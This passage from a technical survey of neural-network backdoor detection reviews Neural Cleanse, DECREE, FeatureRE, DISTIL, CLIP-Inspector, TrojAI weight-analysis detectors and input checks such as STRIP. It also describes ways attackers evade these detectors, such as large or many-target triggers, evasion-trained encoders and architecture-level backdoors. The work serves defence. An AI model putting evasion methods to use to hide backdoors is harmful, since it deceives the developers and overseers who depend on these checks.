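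It also flagged 23 innocent classes in the YouTube Face network and one in the VGG-Face network with the square trigger. Some false alarms are likely when there are many classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of innocent classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the cutoff by chance. Real sizes evidently do not follow the curve exactly, since the clean YouTube Face network had no flagged classes.

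Scanning the YouTube Face network took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones.

None of the six backdoors was inherited. The PubFig network reused layers from another face network, but its backdoor came from poisoned images in the new task's training data.

### Large triggers, many targets and single source classes

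An attacker can defeat the outlier test by making the real trigger large. On the traffic-sign network, whose images are 32×32 pixels, the target class was no longer an outlier once the trigger was larger than 14×14. The limit was 18% of the image on digits and 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues explain that clean classes tend to need larger masks when there are more classes, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

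An attacker can also evade detection by planting backdoors for many classes, because the median is only useful if most classes have no backdoor. If five of the ten classes in the example had masks of 25, the median would fall halfway between 25 and the next size up, and each of the five would score only 0.7. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The search still found a small trigger for each of those classes, so a person looking at the sizes could have noticed them.

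A search for a pattern that works on every image may miss a class-specific backdoor, such as one whose trigger causes the network to misclassify only stop signs as speed limit signs. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but with 43 classes that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues showed that this pairwise search works for one pair of digits.

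### Why a feature extractor has no classes to scan

Neural Cleanse's loss requires a target class t, but a feature extractor without a classification head has no classes. Even when the upstream model comes with its original head, that head may lack the class the backdoor targets, as with Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to a representation at an internal layer.

The developer could scan the complete downstream model once the new head is ready. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tested this with an encoder whose backdoor gave triggered images the features of the house-number digit 1. They trained three classifiers on top of the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and looks for large changes in the output.

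| Classifier built on the backdoored encoder | Neural Cleanse score (cutoff 2) | ABS score (cutoff 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners detected the backdoor only in the classifier that had the attacker's target class. This is a little surprising, since triggered images with nearly identical features should mostly end up in one class whatever the task. Feng and colleagues do not report how the trigger affected the other two classifiers, so it is unclear how much of a backdoor they had. The test also used only one encoder, and Neural Cleanse's score for the classifier it flagged was barely above the cutoff.

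If classifiers for several tasks use the same encoder, finding no backdoor in one does not show that the others are safe. Neural Cleanse cannot be used when a developer compares images directly by their features, because there is no classifier to scan.

### DECREE

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan the encoder itself, using the near-identical features that attacks like BadEncoder give to triggered images. They measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random images, first without the trigger and then with it:

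| Encoder | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.219 | 0.292 |
| Backdoored | 0.244 | 0.990 |

DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that produces this collapse. It uses the same kind of mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse but replaces the target class with a condition on the features:

minimise |m|, with average similarity of f(x′) above 0.99

The average covers all pairs of images in a batch. DECREE doesn't require the features the attacker chose as input, because it searches for any pattern that gives all the images similar features. It also runs one search per encoder instead of one per class.

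To compare encoders that take images of different sizes, DECREE divides the mask size by the largest size possible for the image, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image (32 × 32 × 3). For encoders with a 10×10 white square as the trigger, the search found patterns with an average size of 114 across the three colour channels, which gives 114 ÷ 3,072 = 0.037. DECREE reports a backdoor if this share is below 0.1.

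Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 ResNet encoders, 333 of them with backdoors. It caught 330 of those and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean encoders, an accuracy of 98.9%. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose attackers had tied the trigger to captions instead of an image. Several differently worded captions can serve as the target, which probably left the triggered images' features less tightly grouped. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on the smaller encoders, while training a classifier for Neural Cleanse to scan took more than an hour.

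The defender needs some images but not the original training data. DECREE still separated clean encoders from backdoored ones when Feng and colleagues gave it images from a different dataset. In another test, 50 images worked about as well as 1,000.

These results apply mainly to strong backdoors with small triggers. For the attacks that used a target image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%. DECREE missed the poisoning attack by Saha and colleagues, where the smallest pattern took up a share of about 0.23. That attack's ASR in the test was below 10%, so the miss may matter little. DECREE also missed CTRL, an attack whose trigger spreads across the whole image, and this gap is more serious. The faint triggers that Zhang and colleagues developed for encoders also do not fit DECREE's assumption that the trigger is a small patch.

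An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep triggered images' features apart. Feng and colleagues tried this at increasing strengths, with ten encoders each:

| Weight on evading DECREE | ASR | Share of image | DECREE's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | Backdoored |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | Backdoored |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | Clean |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | Clean |

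They take the falling ASR as evidence that DECREE is hard to evade. But an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works 70% of the time, especially if a failed attempt has no consequences. Jin and colleagues kept the 0.1 threshold when they later ran DECREE on backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning.

### Triggers that change the whole image

Mask size is a poor guide when the trigger is a slight warp or a colour filter, because these change nearly every pixel. Wang, Mei and colleagues looked instead for regularities in the features (*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, 2022). They found that triggered images tend to have nearly the same values on a subset of features, whatever else the images show. If there were three features and the third reflected the trigger, triggered images might have the feature values (4, 1, 9), (0, 3, 9) and (2, 2, 9).

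Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network after its last convolutional layer, which in many networks is roughly where f ends and g begins. It then searches for two things together. One is a small network that transforms images, which can represent a warp or a filter as well as a patch. The other is a mask over the features, which picks out the subset that the trigger controls. Three limits keep the search realistic:

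- The transformed image must stay close to the original.
- The selected features must be nearly constant across transformed images.
- The mask must select only a small part of the features.

FeatureRE then replaces the selected features of clean images with their average values from transformed images. If the model then assigns more than 80% of the clean images to the class under test, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. It tests each class separately, so it does not rely on most classes not being backdoor targets.

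The method's average detection accuracy was 93% across four datasets and several kinds of attack. On digit networks with WaNet, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image, it detected nine of ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. On traffic-sign networks, it detected eight of ten with no false alarms. The best of four older scanners detected seven of the backdoored digit networks and five of the backdoored traffic-sign networks.

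FeatureRE works on features, but it needs class scores from g to judge whether a trigger succeeds, and it needs labelled images from every class. A developer can use it on a finished downstream model but not on an extractor alone.

### Reconstruction without clean images

A defender may have no suitable images for reconstructing the trigger. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) instead starts from a random image, or even pure noise, and searches for changes that strongly activate the network's neurons. A backdoored network tends to have a few neurons that such changes can activate unusually strongly.

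*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the trigger with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the suspect network's gradients push the picture towards a chosen target class and away from a chosen source class. Because the generator has learned what images normally look like, it is less likely than a direct pixel search to produce an adversarial pattern that would also fool a clean network. Adding random noise at each step discourages patterns that work only when every pixel is exactly right.

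The reconstruction needs no clean images, but judging the result does. DISTIL adds the pattern to held-out images from the source class and calculates

score = average (probability of target class − probability of source class)

If the network gives the altered images an average probability of 0.90 for the target and 0.05 for the source, the score is 0.85. DISTIL repeats this for every pair of classes and uses the highest score to decide whether the network has a backdoor.

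The team compared it with 11 other detectors on BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, and on networks from TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection. Its average accuracy on BackdoorBench was 88.5%, with similar results for convolutional networks and vision transformers. The TrojAI results were more mixed:

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
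| 1 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 11 | 52.9% | 61.7% | 80.4% |

K-Arm, which searches pixels but concentrates on the most promising classes, did better in rounds 0, 1 and 3. DISTIL's advantage was largest in round 11, where networks have up to 130 classes and some triggers work only in a certain place or colour. Neural Cleanse was barely better than guessing in that round, despite its perfect record on the original six networks.

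The paper calls these figures accuracy, but the supplement to *DISTIL* labels the same DISTIL figures AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% means the scores are no better than chance. It does not measure how many mistakes a detector would make with a fixed cutoff.

Replacing the diffusion model with a direct pixel search cut the round 11 result from 80.4% to 57.4%, so the generator contributes a lot. Searching every pair of source and target classes is slow, averaging 14.4 hours per network in that round. A faster version pairs each target with only the least similar source class and takes 0.2 hours. In Mirzaei and colleagues' results, it scored 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than the full search in every round, although they describe its detection power as unchanged.

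DISTIL performed much worse on object detectors, at 63.7%, although no other method exceeded 54.3%. This weakness is significant because developers often build object detectors on copied convolutional layers. DISTIL also cannot scan a feature extractor without a classifier, because it uses class probabilities to guide its search.

### CLIP-Inspector

A developer can adapt CLIP to a new task by prompt tuning, which leaves its image and text encoders frozen and trains only the lists of numbers that represent the wording of the phrases CLIP compares with each image. One version adds a small network that adjusts the wording for each image. An attacker who does the tuning can hide a backdoor in this network, where scanning the image encoder would not find it.

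*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) scans the complete classifier instead. For each class on a list of possible targets, it searches for a change to the whole image that alters no pixel value by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale. The search maximises the average margin by which the target class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes, measured over 1,000 unlabelled images that need not belong to any of the classes.

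A backdoored class should be easy to reach, so CLIP-Inspector measures how often each class's candidate trigger works on other images and how low the loss was during the search. It converts each measurement to a number of standard deviations from the average for all classes, combines the two, and standardises the result again. It reports a backdoor if any class scores at least 2 standard deviations above the average.

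Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 10 clean and 40 backdoored models built on a vision transformer. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly, missing two backdoors and wrongly flagging one clean model. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse identified the right target class in only four of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 140 classes. It searches for small masks, whereas some of these triggers were faint changes to the whole image.

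All three errors involved datasets on which the models were not very accurate, such as aircraft types and textures. Jindal and colleagues suggest that a backdoored class stands out less when classes are hard to tell apart. One of the misses was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with only ten classes. Because the method uses the mean and standard deviation, no score can exceed 3 with ten classes, which is only a little above the cutoff.

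The team also trained a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, so that the close approximations a search might find would not work. CLIP-Inspector still detected it reliably, and the attack success rate fell from 98.5% to 64.4%.

A smaller test by Jindal and colleagues is more relevant to inherited backdoors. They planted backdoors in CLIP's image encoder with three different triggers, and the unchanged method detected all of them. CLIP needs no trained head, so a defender with a list of class names can scan a downloaded copy as it is. But the defender has to guess which classes an attacker might target, whereas the list used in the main tests always included the actual target.

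### False alarms and natural backdoors

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 downloadable encoders have one. At the error rates from Feng and colleagues' tests, DECREE would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 18 of the 990 clean encoders. Most alarms would be false even though the detector is almost 99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten, as CLIP-Inspector did in its small test, would raise 99 false alarms.

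Some of these alarms may point to a real weakness that nobody planted. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues looked for such natural backdoors in 54 honestly trained models from trusted sources, including the official PyTorch website. They found 315, with at least one in each of the 40 image classifiers and 14 text models.

One study defines a backdoor by how the model behaves, regardless of how the backdoor arose. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and a single transformation must make it assign most inputs from one or more classes to a target class, without changing what a person would see in those inputs. To find natural backdoors, the researchers used 20 known attacks as templates and searched for triggers of the same kinds, such as patches, warps and colour filters.

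One of the triggers was a patch for a VGG-16 from the PyTorch website. It covered 0.9% of the image, about 22×22 pixels, and made the model assign 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to one class. A planted trigger shown for comparison covered 4.6%, so a small reconstructed trigger is not proof of tampering. Some of the 315 backdoors are weaker, because the count includes triggers that work on only one source class. In a DenseNet-161, for example, one trigger made the model classify cats as birds by adding a different pattern to each image.

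*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, reports that existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315. Those scanners mostly look for the kinds of trigger that attackers plant and can miss natural weaknesses of other kinds. The study attributes natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data, and partly to the network's design and training method.

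Whether a natural backdoor should count as a detection depends on what the developer wants to know. It is a false alarm for a developer deciding whether to trust the model's publisher, but it matters to one about to put the model in a security system, because an attacker can download the same public weights and compute the trigger. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about Neural Cleanse, which flagged some classes that nobody had targeted but that were unusually easy to attack.

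But a detector that counted every natural backdoor would be useless for choosing between models, since all 54 had at least one. A natural trigger that works on a published classifier may also stop working once a developer replaces the head. Salman and colleagues' chain-link pattern shows that some natural weaknesses do carry over, but an attacker who plants a backdoor can design it to keep working after reuse.

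Detector tests should therefore report natural backdoors separately from planted ones. When a detector flags a downloaded model, a developer who has a reference copy of the same weights can try the reconstructed trigger on that copy. If the trigger works equally well on both, the weakness was probably there before anyone could have tampered with the downloaded version.

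## Checking the weights: source, reference copy and statistics

A developer can check a downloaded network in several ways before running it or searching it for triggers. The easiest is to confirm that the file is the one its publisher released. If a clean version of the same network exists, the developer can also compare the two sets of weights. Otherwise, the developer can look for statistical traces that backdoors tend to leave in weights, but a detector must first be trained on many other networks.

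### Whether the file is the publisher's

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so a developer can compute the hash of a downloaded file and compare it with the one the publisher lists. This comparison won't reveal a replaced file if the attacker can also edit the page that lists the hash. A digital signature protects against this because the publisher creates it from the file with a private key, and an attacker who replaces the file cannot produce a valid signature without that key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

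Gu and colleagues examined such checks in 2017 at the Caffe Model Zoo, which they describe as the most popular source of pretrained networks at the time. It listed 39 models, usually each with its own page and download link. The Zoo's download script compared the file with the hash on the page, but 22 of the pages gave no hash. On the page for the Network in Network model, the hash did not match the file. That page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The publisher had probably updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash, but a file swapped by an attacker would have looked the same to users.

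The Zoo's index was a wiki, so an attacker could also have redirected a link to a new page with a backdoored file and a matching hash. Other software libraries had scripts for converting the Zoo's models to their own formats, and these scripts could have spread a backdoored model further. A converted file has a different hash, so someone who downloads only that file can't check it against the original hash. Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories require digital signatures. Their audit covered one repository in 2017, so it doesn't show how carefully people check files today.

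A valid signature only identifies who released a file, and the publisher may be the attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes an attacker who uploads a backdoored copy of a Hugging Face model under a similar name. This attacker could sign the upload with their own key.

Honest publishers can sign backdoored files too, and the signature will be valid if the backdoor was there before signing. The publisher may have trained the model on poisoned images from the web, or an employee may have interfered with the training. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code.

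### Backdoors in the network definition

Weights can't be run without a network definition, which specifies the layers and how they connect. An attacker can put a backdoor in the definition without changing the weights.

In *A Backdoor Attack Scheme with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024) modified a finished ResNet-18 by adding a path from the input image to the end of the feature extractor, bypassing the convolutional layers. A fixed calculation on this path checks for the trigger, a pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 1 on the 0–255 scale. If the trigger is present, the path adds a large number to the features, which disrupts the classification; otherwise it adds almost nothing.

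The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81%. It fell to 73% when the researchers put the trigger on every test image from one of the ten classes, and to 41% when they did this for five classes. Each class accounts for about 8 points of the original accuracy, so the network must have misclassified nearly every triggered image.

The extra path has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning cannot remove it. A developer who copies the whole extractor, including its definition, also copies the path. However, anyone who reads the definition can see a connection that a normal ResNet-18 lacks. Reese and colleagues left such backdoors out of TrojAI because, they argued, a buyer can easily compare a network's structure with the published design and ask the supplier to justify any difference.

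A developer can avoid the problem by building a standard ResNet-18 from a trusted library and loading only the downloaded weights into it, which leaves out the extra path. This doesn't work for a custom design with no published version. It also doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights, such as Wei and colleagues' aliasing backdoor, which changes the first layer's filter values but not the network's structure.

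### Comparing with a reference copy

Suppose an unfamiliar account offers a ResNet-50 described as a plain copy of a well-known release. Every one of its roughly 23.5 million weights should match the original. Four of them might look like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 0.412 | −0.087 | 0.230 | 0.051 |
| Downloaded file | 0.412 | −0.087 | 0.251 | 0.051 |
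| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0 |

A weight of 0.251 looks normal until the developer subtracts the corresponding weight in the reference copy. Comparing hashes would also show that the files differ, but subtraction identifies which layers changed, and it works when the two files are in different formats. If one format stores numbers less precisely, rounding causes tiny differences in many weights, but none larger than that format's maximum rounding error.

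This comparison would expose some of the attacks described earlier. For example, Jia and colleagues planted a BadEncoder backdoor in a ResNet-50 that Google had published, so anyone with Google's original could see that the weights had changed. A developer who froze the copied layers can also run the check on a finished downstream model.

An attacker can explain the difference by describing the file as an improved version, perhaps one fine-tuned on medical images. Honest fine-tuning can change every weight, so the developer must decide whether the changes look like fine-tuning or tampering. This is still easier than judging the raw weights, because subtracting the reference weights leaves only what changed after the original training. Reese and colleagues say that backdoors were significantly easier to detect in networks fine-tuned from a single source, since a detector could examine the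 changes from that source for anything odd.

Often there is no suitable reference copy, since the publisher may have trained the network from scratch and released only one version. Another network with the same design is a poor substitute because two backdoor-free training runs that start from different random weights usually end with very different weights. The order of the filters in a layer is also arbitrary. If two filters swap places and the next layer's weights for them swap too, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows large differences in both layers.

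The reference copy must also be clean. If the original release already had a backdoor, a faithful copy will match it perfectly.

### Training a detector on other networks

Researchers can train a detector to judge weights by giving it many networks labelled as backdoored or clean. The TrojAI programme produced such collections on a large scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019, and NIST ran the tests. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* web page, the programme aimed to develop software that could detect backdoors in finished AI systems before deployment.

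Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. In each round, they released some networks for the research teams to learn from and kept others secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on the hidden networks without an internet connection, so nobody could study a hidden network by hand or send out information about it. Most rounds had two hidden sets, one for the official scores and a holdout set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the first through repeated submissions.

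Linear weight analysis, one of the methods in the final report, treats a network's weights as a long list of numbers and looks for a weighted sum that separates clean networks from backdoored ones. It first subtracts a reference model, if there is one, and rescales the weights so that layers with large values do not dominate. To narrow down the list, it then trains a simple classifier on each block of weights separately and keeps the 25 blocks that best distinguish the two groups. Finally, it tests each weight in those blocks individually.

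That second test calculates an AUROC for each weight, treating the weight's value as if it were a detector's score. Suppose a certain weight has these values in six training networks, after subtraction:

| | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Backdoored | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.050 |

There are nine ways to pair a backdoored network with a clean one. The backdoored value is higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. The method ranks weights by their distance from 0.5, the score of a useless weight, because a weight that is consistently lower in backdoored networks is just as informative. It keeps the top 1,000 and uses them to calculate

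probability of a backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of 1,000 values, and w and b are numbers learned from the training networks. If w·x + b is 2, the probability is 88%, and if it is −2, the probability is 12%.

With so many weights to choose from, some will separate the training networks by luck. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten networks out of 20, so a weight unrelated to backdoors has a 2 in 184,756 chance of perfectly separating ten clean networks from ten backdoored ones, with either group having the higher values. Among 23.5 million such weights, about 250 would do so. TrojAI's image-classification round of September 2022 supplied 288 training networks, which makes perfect separation by luck very unlikely. Many useless weights would still look mildly informative, so a detector's score on its own training networks is weak evidence that it works.

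### Scores on image networks

The table compares the AUROC of this method, with and without a reference model, to the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in the same rounds.

| TrojAI round | Weights, with reference | Weights, no reference | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
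| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

Subtracting a reference model helped in the first two rounds. It also raised the score from 0.90 to 0.97 in a round on question-answering language models, but made no difference in two rounds on game-playing agents.

In the last object-detection round, the method did about as well as guessing either way. A different weight-based detector, which computes statistics such as the mean and spread of each layer's weights, reached 0.75. Reese and colleagues say the variety of triggers in the round may explain why another method failed there. The round also had only 121 training networks, spread over three designs.

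In the four earlier image-classification rounds, from June 2020 to February 2021, the best inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as networks grew. Weight analysis is usually much faster once the detector is trained, but it worked best on small networks. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is easier to conceal in a large network because many small changes can add up to a strong effect. Larger networks also have more features to examine, so a detector needs more training examples, which may partly explain why weight analysis did worse on them.

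Inversion gives a developer a pattern to try on other images, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest screening many models by their weights and using inversion to check the suspicious ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still give unreliable probabilities, because AUROC measures only how it ranks networks. TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% scores 0.69, while giving a clean network a 99% probability of having a backdoor scores 4.6. In August 2020, one team's detector had an AUROC of 0.71 but an average cross-entropy of 6.19, so it ranked networks better than chance but gave very low probabilities to many correct answers. The programme later made AUROC its main measure because teams were spending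 so much effort adjusting their probabilities. But a developer checking a single downloaded network has no others to rank it against, and so needs an accurate probability.

### Networks trained from scratch

Linear weight analysis assumes that a weight in a given position plays a similar role in every network. This is reasonable if all the networks started from the same pretrained network, but not if each started from its own random weights. Sorting the weights in each block can help, because the order of the filters then no longer matters. For example, (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1) both become (−1, 2, 3). However, sorting also removes information about each weight's position.

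To measure the effect, Reese and colleagues compared networks that had started from random weights with networks that had started from pretrained weights. The first set came from a 2022 competition described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), and the second came from TrojAI's September 2022 round.

| Networks | Starting weights | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
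|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the detector work on three of the four random-start tasks but made it worse on networks with a common origin. The figures are rough because each random-start test used only about 25 networks at a time, averaged over several trials. Elsewhere, the final report gives the sorted method 0.99 for the September 2022 round as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the three scores here.

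TrojAI's testers trained networks from scratch whenever they could, partly to make detection harder. Reese and colleagues say that inversion worked better on these networks, while weight analysis worked better on fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned networks are the more realistic test for a developer worried about tampered copies of popular models, because an attacker who re-uploads a popular model starts from its published weights. Still, a common origin is not enough for weight analysis to succeed, since it did not succeed on the object-detection networks of February 2023, which also started from public pretrained models.

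### A check that reuse defeats

Another TrojAI method checks only the final layer of the classifier head. To send every triggered image to the target class, the head has to map a much wider range of features to that class than to the others, which tends to give the class unusually large weights. In most common designs the features are never negative, so the detector can add up each class's weights and look for an outlier.

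Suppose the sums for four classes are 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8. The detector uses Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

Q = (4.8 − 1.2) ÷ (4.8 − 0.9) = 0.92

The maximum is 1, so the fourth class stands out clearly.

This quick test is of little use for inherited backdoors. The developer discards the upstream head, which contains the large weights, and trains a new one on clean images. That training should not produce the same imbalance, even if the copied layers still react to the trigger. The developer must therefore run the test on the upstream model before removing its head and, as with Neural Cleanse, that head must include the target class.

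The same caution applies to the high scores elsewhere in TrojAI. The image rounds tested complete models, including their original heads. A detector trained on such models may rely on traces in the head, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work on the copied layers alone.

### Overfitting to the test

TrojAI's testers also checked whether detectors had learned general signs of a backdoor or only features specific to one round. They used three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each round's detectors on the networks from the other two.

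Many detectors did badly on networks from outside their own round. One team's December detectors did well on the December networks but poorly on the other two sets. Another team's February detectors did well only on the February networks. The team that included Purdue University improved over time, and by February some of its detectors also worked well on the August networks and reasonably well on the December ones.

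In the February round, some detectors scored far better on the training networks than on the two hidden sets. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the former but poorly on the latter. But scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so the teams do not seem to have used repeated submissions to learn about the official test set.

A later analysis of the September 2022 round covered 96 of the better detectors, from six teams. They judged 87% of networks correctly when the network had more than 15 classes, but only 76% when it had fewer. Accuracy on backdoored networks also fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was an Instagram-style colour filter. For some teams, accuracy depended on the network's design as well. One team's detectors were right about 95% of ResNet-50s but only 67% of MobileNets.

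In later rounds, the testers released fewer training networks, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored example, to see whether detectors could work with as few as a real defender would have. Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted their methods, but they list overfitting among the programme's persistent problems.

### Backdoors trained to look clean

These scores would be of little use if attackers could easily make backdoored weights look normal. Mazeika and colleagues organised their competition to test this. They made the backdoored networks by fine-tuning clean ones, with a penalty for differing from clean networks. They also trained each backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, which makes inversion harder.

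In one part of the competition, entrants tried to make backdoors harder to detect. Each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers, all with an ASR above 97%, and the organisers ran three detectors on them. The best detector scored 0.94 on ordinary backdoors and 0.74 on the organisers' own evasive ones. Against the three winning entries, it scored between 0.49 and 0.54, which is about chance.

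The organisers then used one of the winning methods to produce 1,000 new digit networks, half of them backdoored, and asked entrants to detect the backdoors. The table shows the results for this final round and for the main detection contest, which used the organisers' evasive backdoors on four image datasets.

| Detector | Main contest | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
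| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |

The detector MNTD learns which test inputs to feed a network and how to judge its outputs. In the final round, MNTD and ABS did no better than guessing, but two teams separated the clean and backdoored networks perfectly, and a third scored 0.997.

Two of the most successful teams analyzed the weights directly. Exness, which won the main contest, calculated simple summary statistics for each layer and trained a basic model on them. The team from Indiana University Bloomington, one of two with perfect scores in the final round, fed the weights into a classifier designed for time series. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors will not necessarily evade new ones, and that planting a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights may be difficult.

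That is encouraging for defenders, but the conditions favoured them. In the main contest, entrants had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, with the same designs, datasets and kinds of attack as the hidden test networks. The final round used only five-layer digit classifiers, which are far smaller than a ResNet-50. Someone who has downloaded one network from an unknown attacker has no such collection. They would have to guess which attack to imitate, then train many clean and backdoored versions of the same design. An attacker who sees the new detectors can also adapt again, and the competition ended before anyone could try.

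Detecting a backdoor also proved much easier than finding its trigger. In a separate contest, entrants received networks they knew had backdoors and had to mark where on the image the trigger went. The winning team's answers overlapped with the true locations by 28% on average, where 100% would be a perfect match.

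## Detecting triggered inputs while the model is in use

A backdoor does nothing until the model receives an image with the trigger, so a developer who found nothing suspicious in the weights can still catch the attack by checking each incoming image. Two older methods look for triggered images in the training data instead, but they rarely help a developer who inherits layers.

### Searching the training data

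Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's outputs for every training image. They then use these outputs to split the images under each label into two clusters. A stop sign with a sticker, mislabelled "speed limit", still produces some stop-sign features, so the poisoned images end up in a separate cluster. The algorithm always makes two clusters, so the defender has to judge whether one is suspicious, for example by its size. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a speed-limit class with 15% poisoned images split 85 to 15. In a test on images of digits, 10% of them poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy.

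The spectral signatures method, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, finds the direction v in which the features of a class vary most and scores each image by its distance from the average in that direction:

score = ((f(x) − average features) · v)²

Poisoned images add variation in their own direction as a group, so they tend to score highest. The defender deletes the top scorers and retrains. When Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, one round of deletion left at most seven, and the retrained ResNet reacted to the trigger about as little as a clean one.

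Both methods need the poisoned images, and a developer who inherits layers usually receives only the weights.

An honest publisher who collected images from the web could run these checks before releasing a model, but they don't always work. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) hid 100 poisoned images among 800 and ran the spectral method on the class that contained them. In most of the class pairs tested, the method found none of the poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. Encoders trained without labels are also harder to check because there are no labels to sort the images by. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that the features of poisoned images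 in such encoders largely overlap with those of the target class.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check images one at a time as they arrive. The method relies on the fact that a strong trigger works on almost any picture:

1. Make several copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run the model on every blend and record the class probabilities.
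3. Calculate the average entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty.
4. Flag the incoming image if the average is below a cutoff.

A stop sign blended with a picture of a warning sign should leave the model unsure. If the stop sign carries a trigger that survives the blending, the model keeps choosing the target class with confidence. The average entropy over N blends is

H = −(1/N) × Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ × log₂(pₙᵢ)

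where pₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. Here are two inputs with two blends each:

| Input | P(stop) | P(speed limit) | P(warning) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
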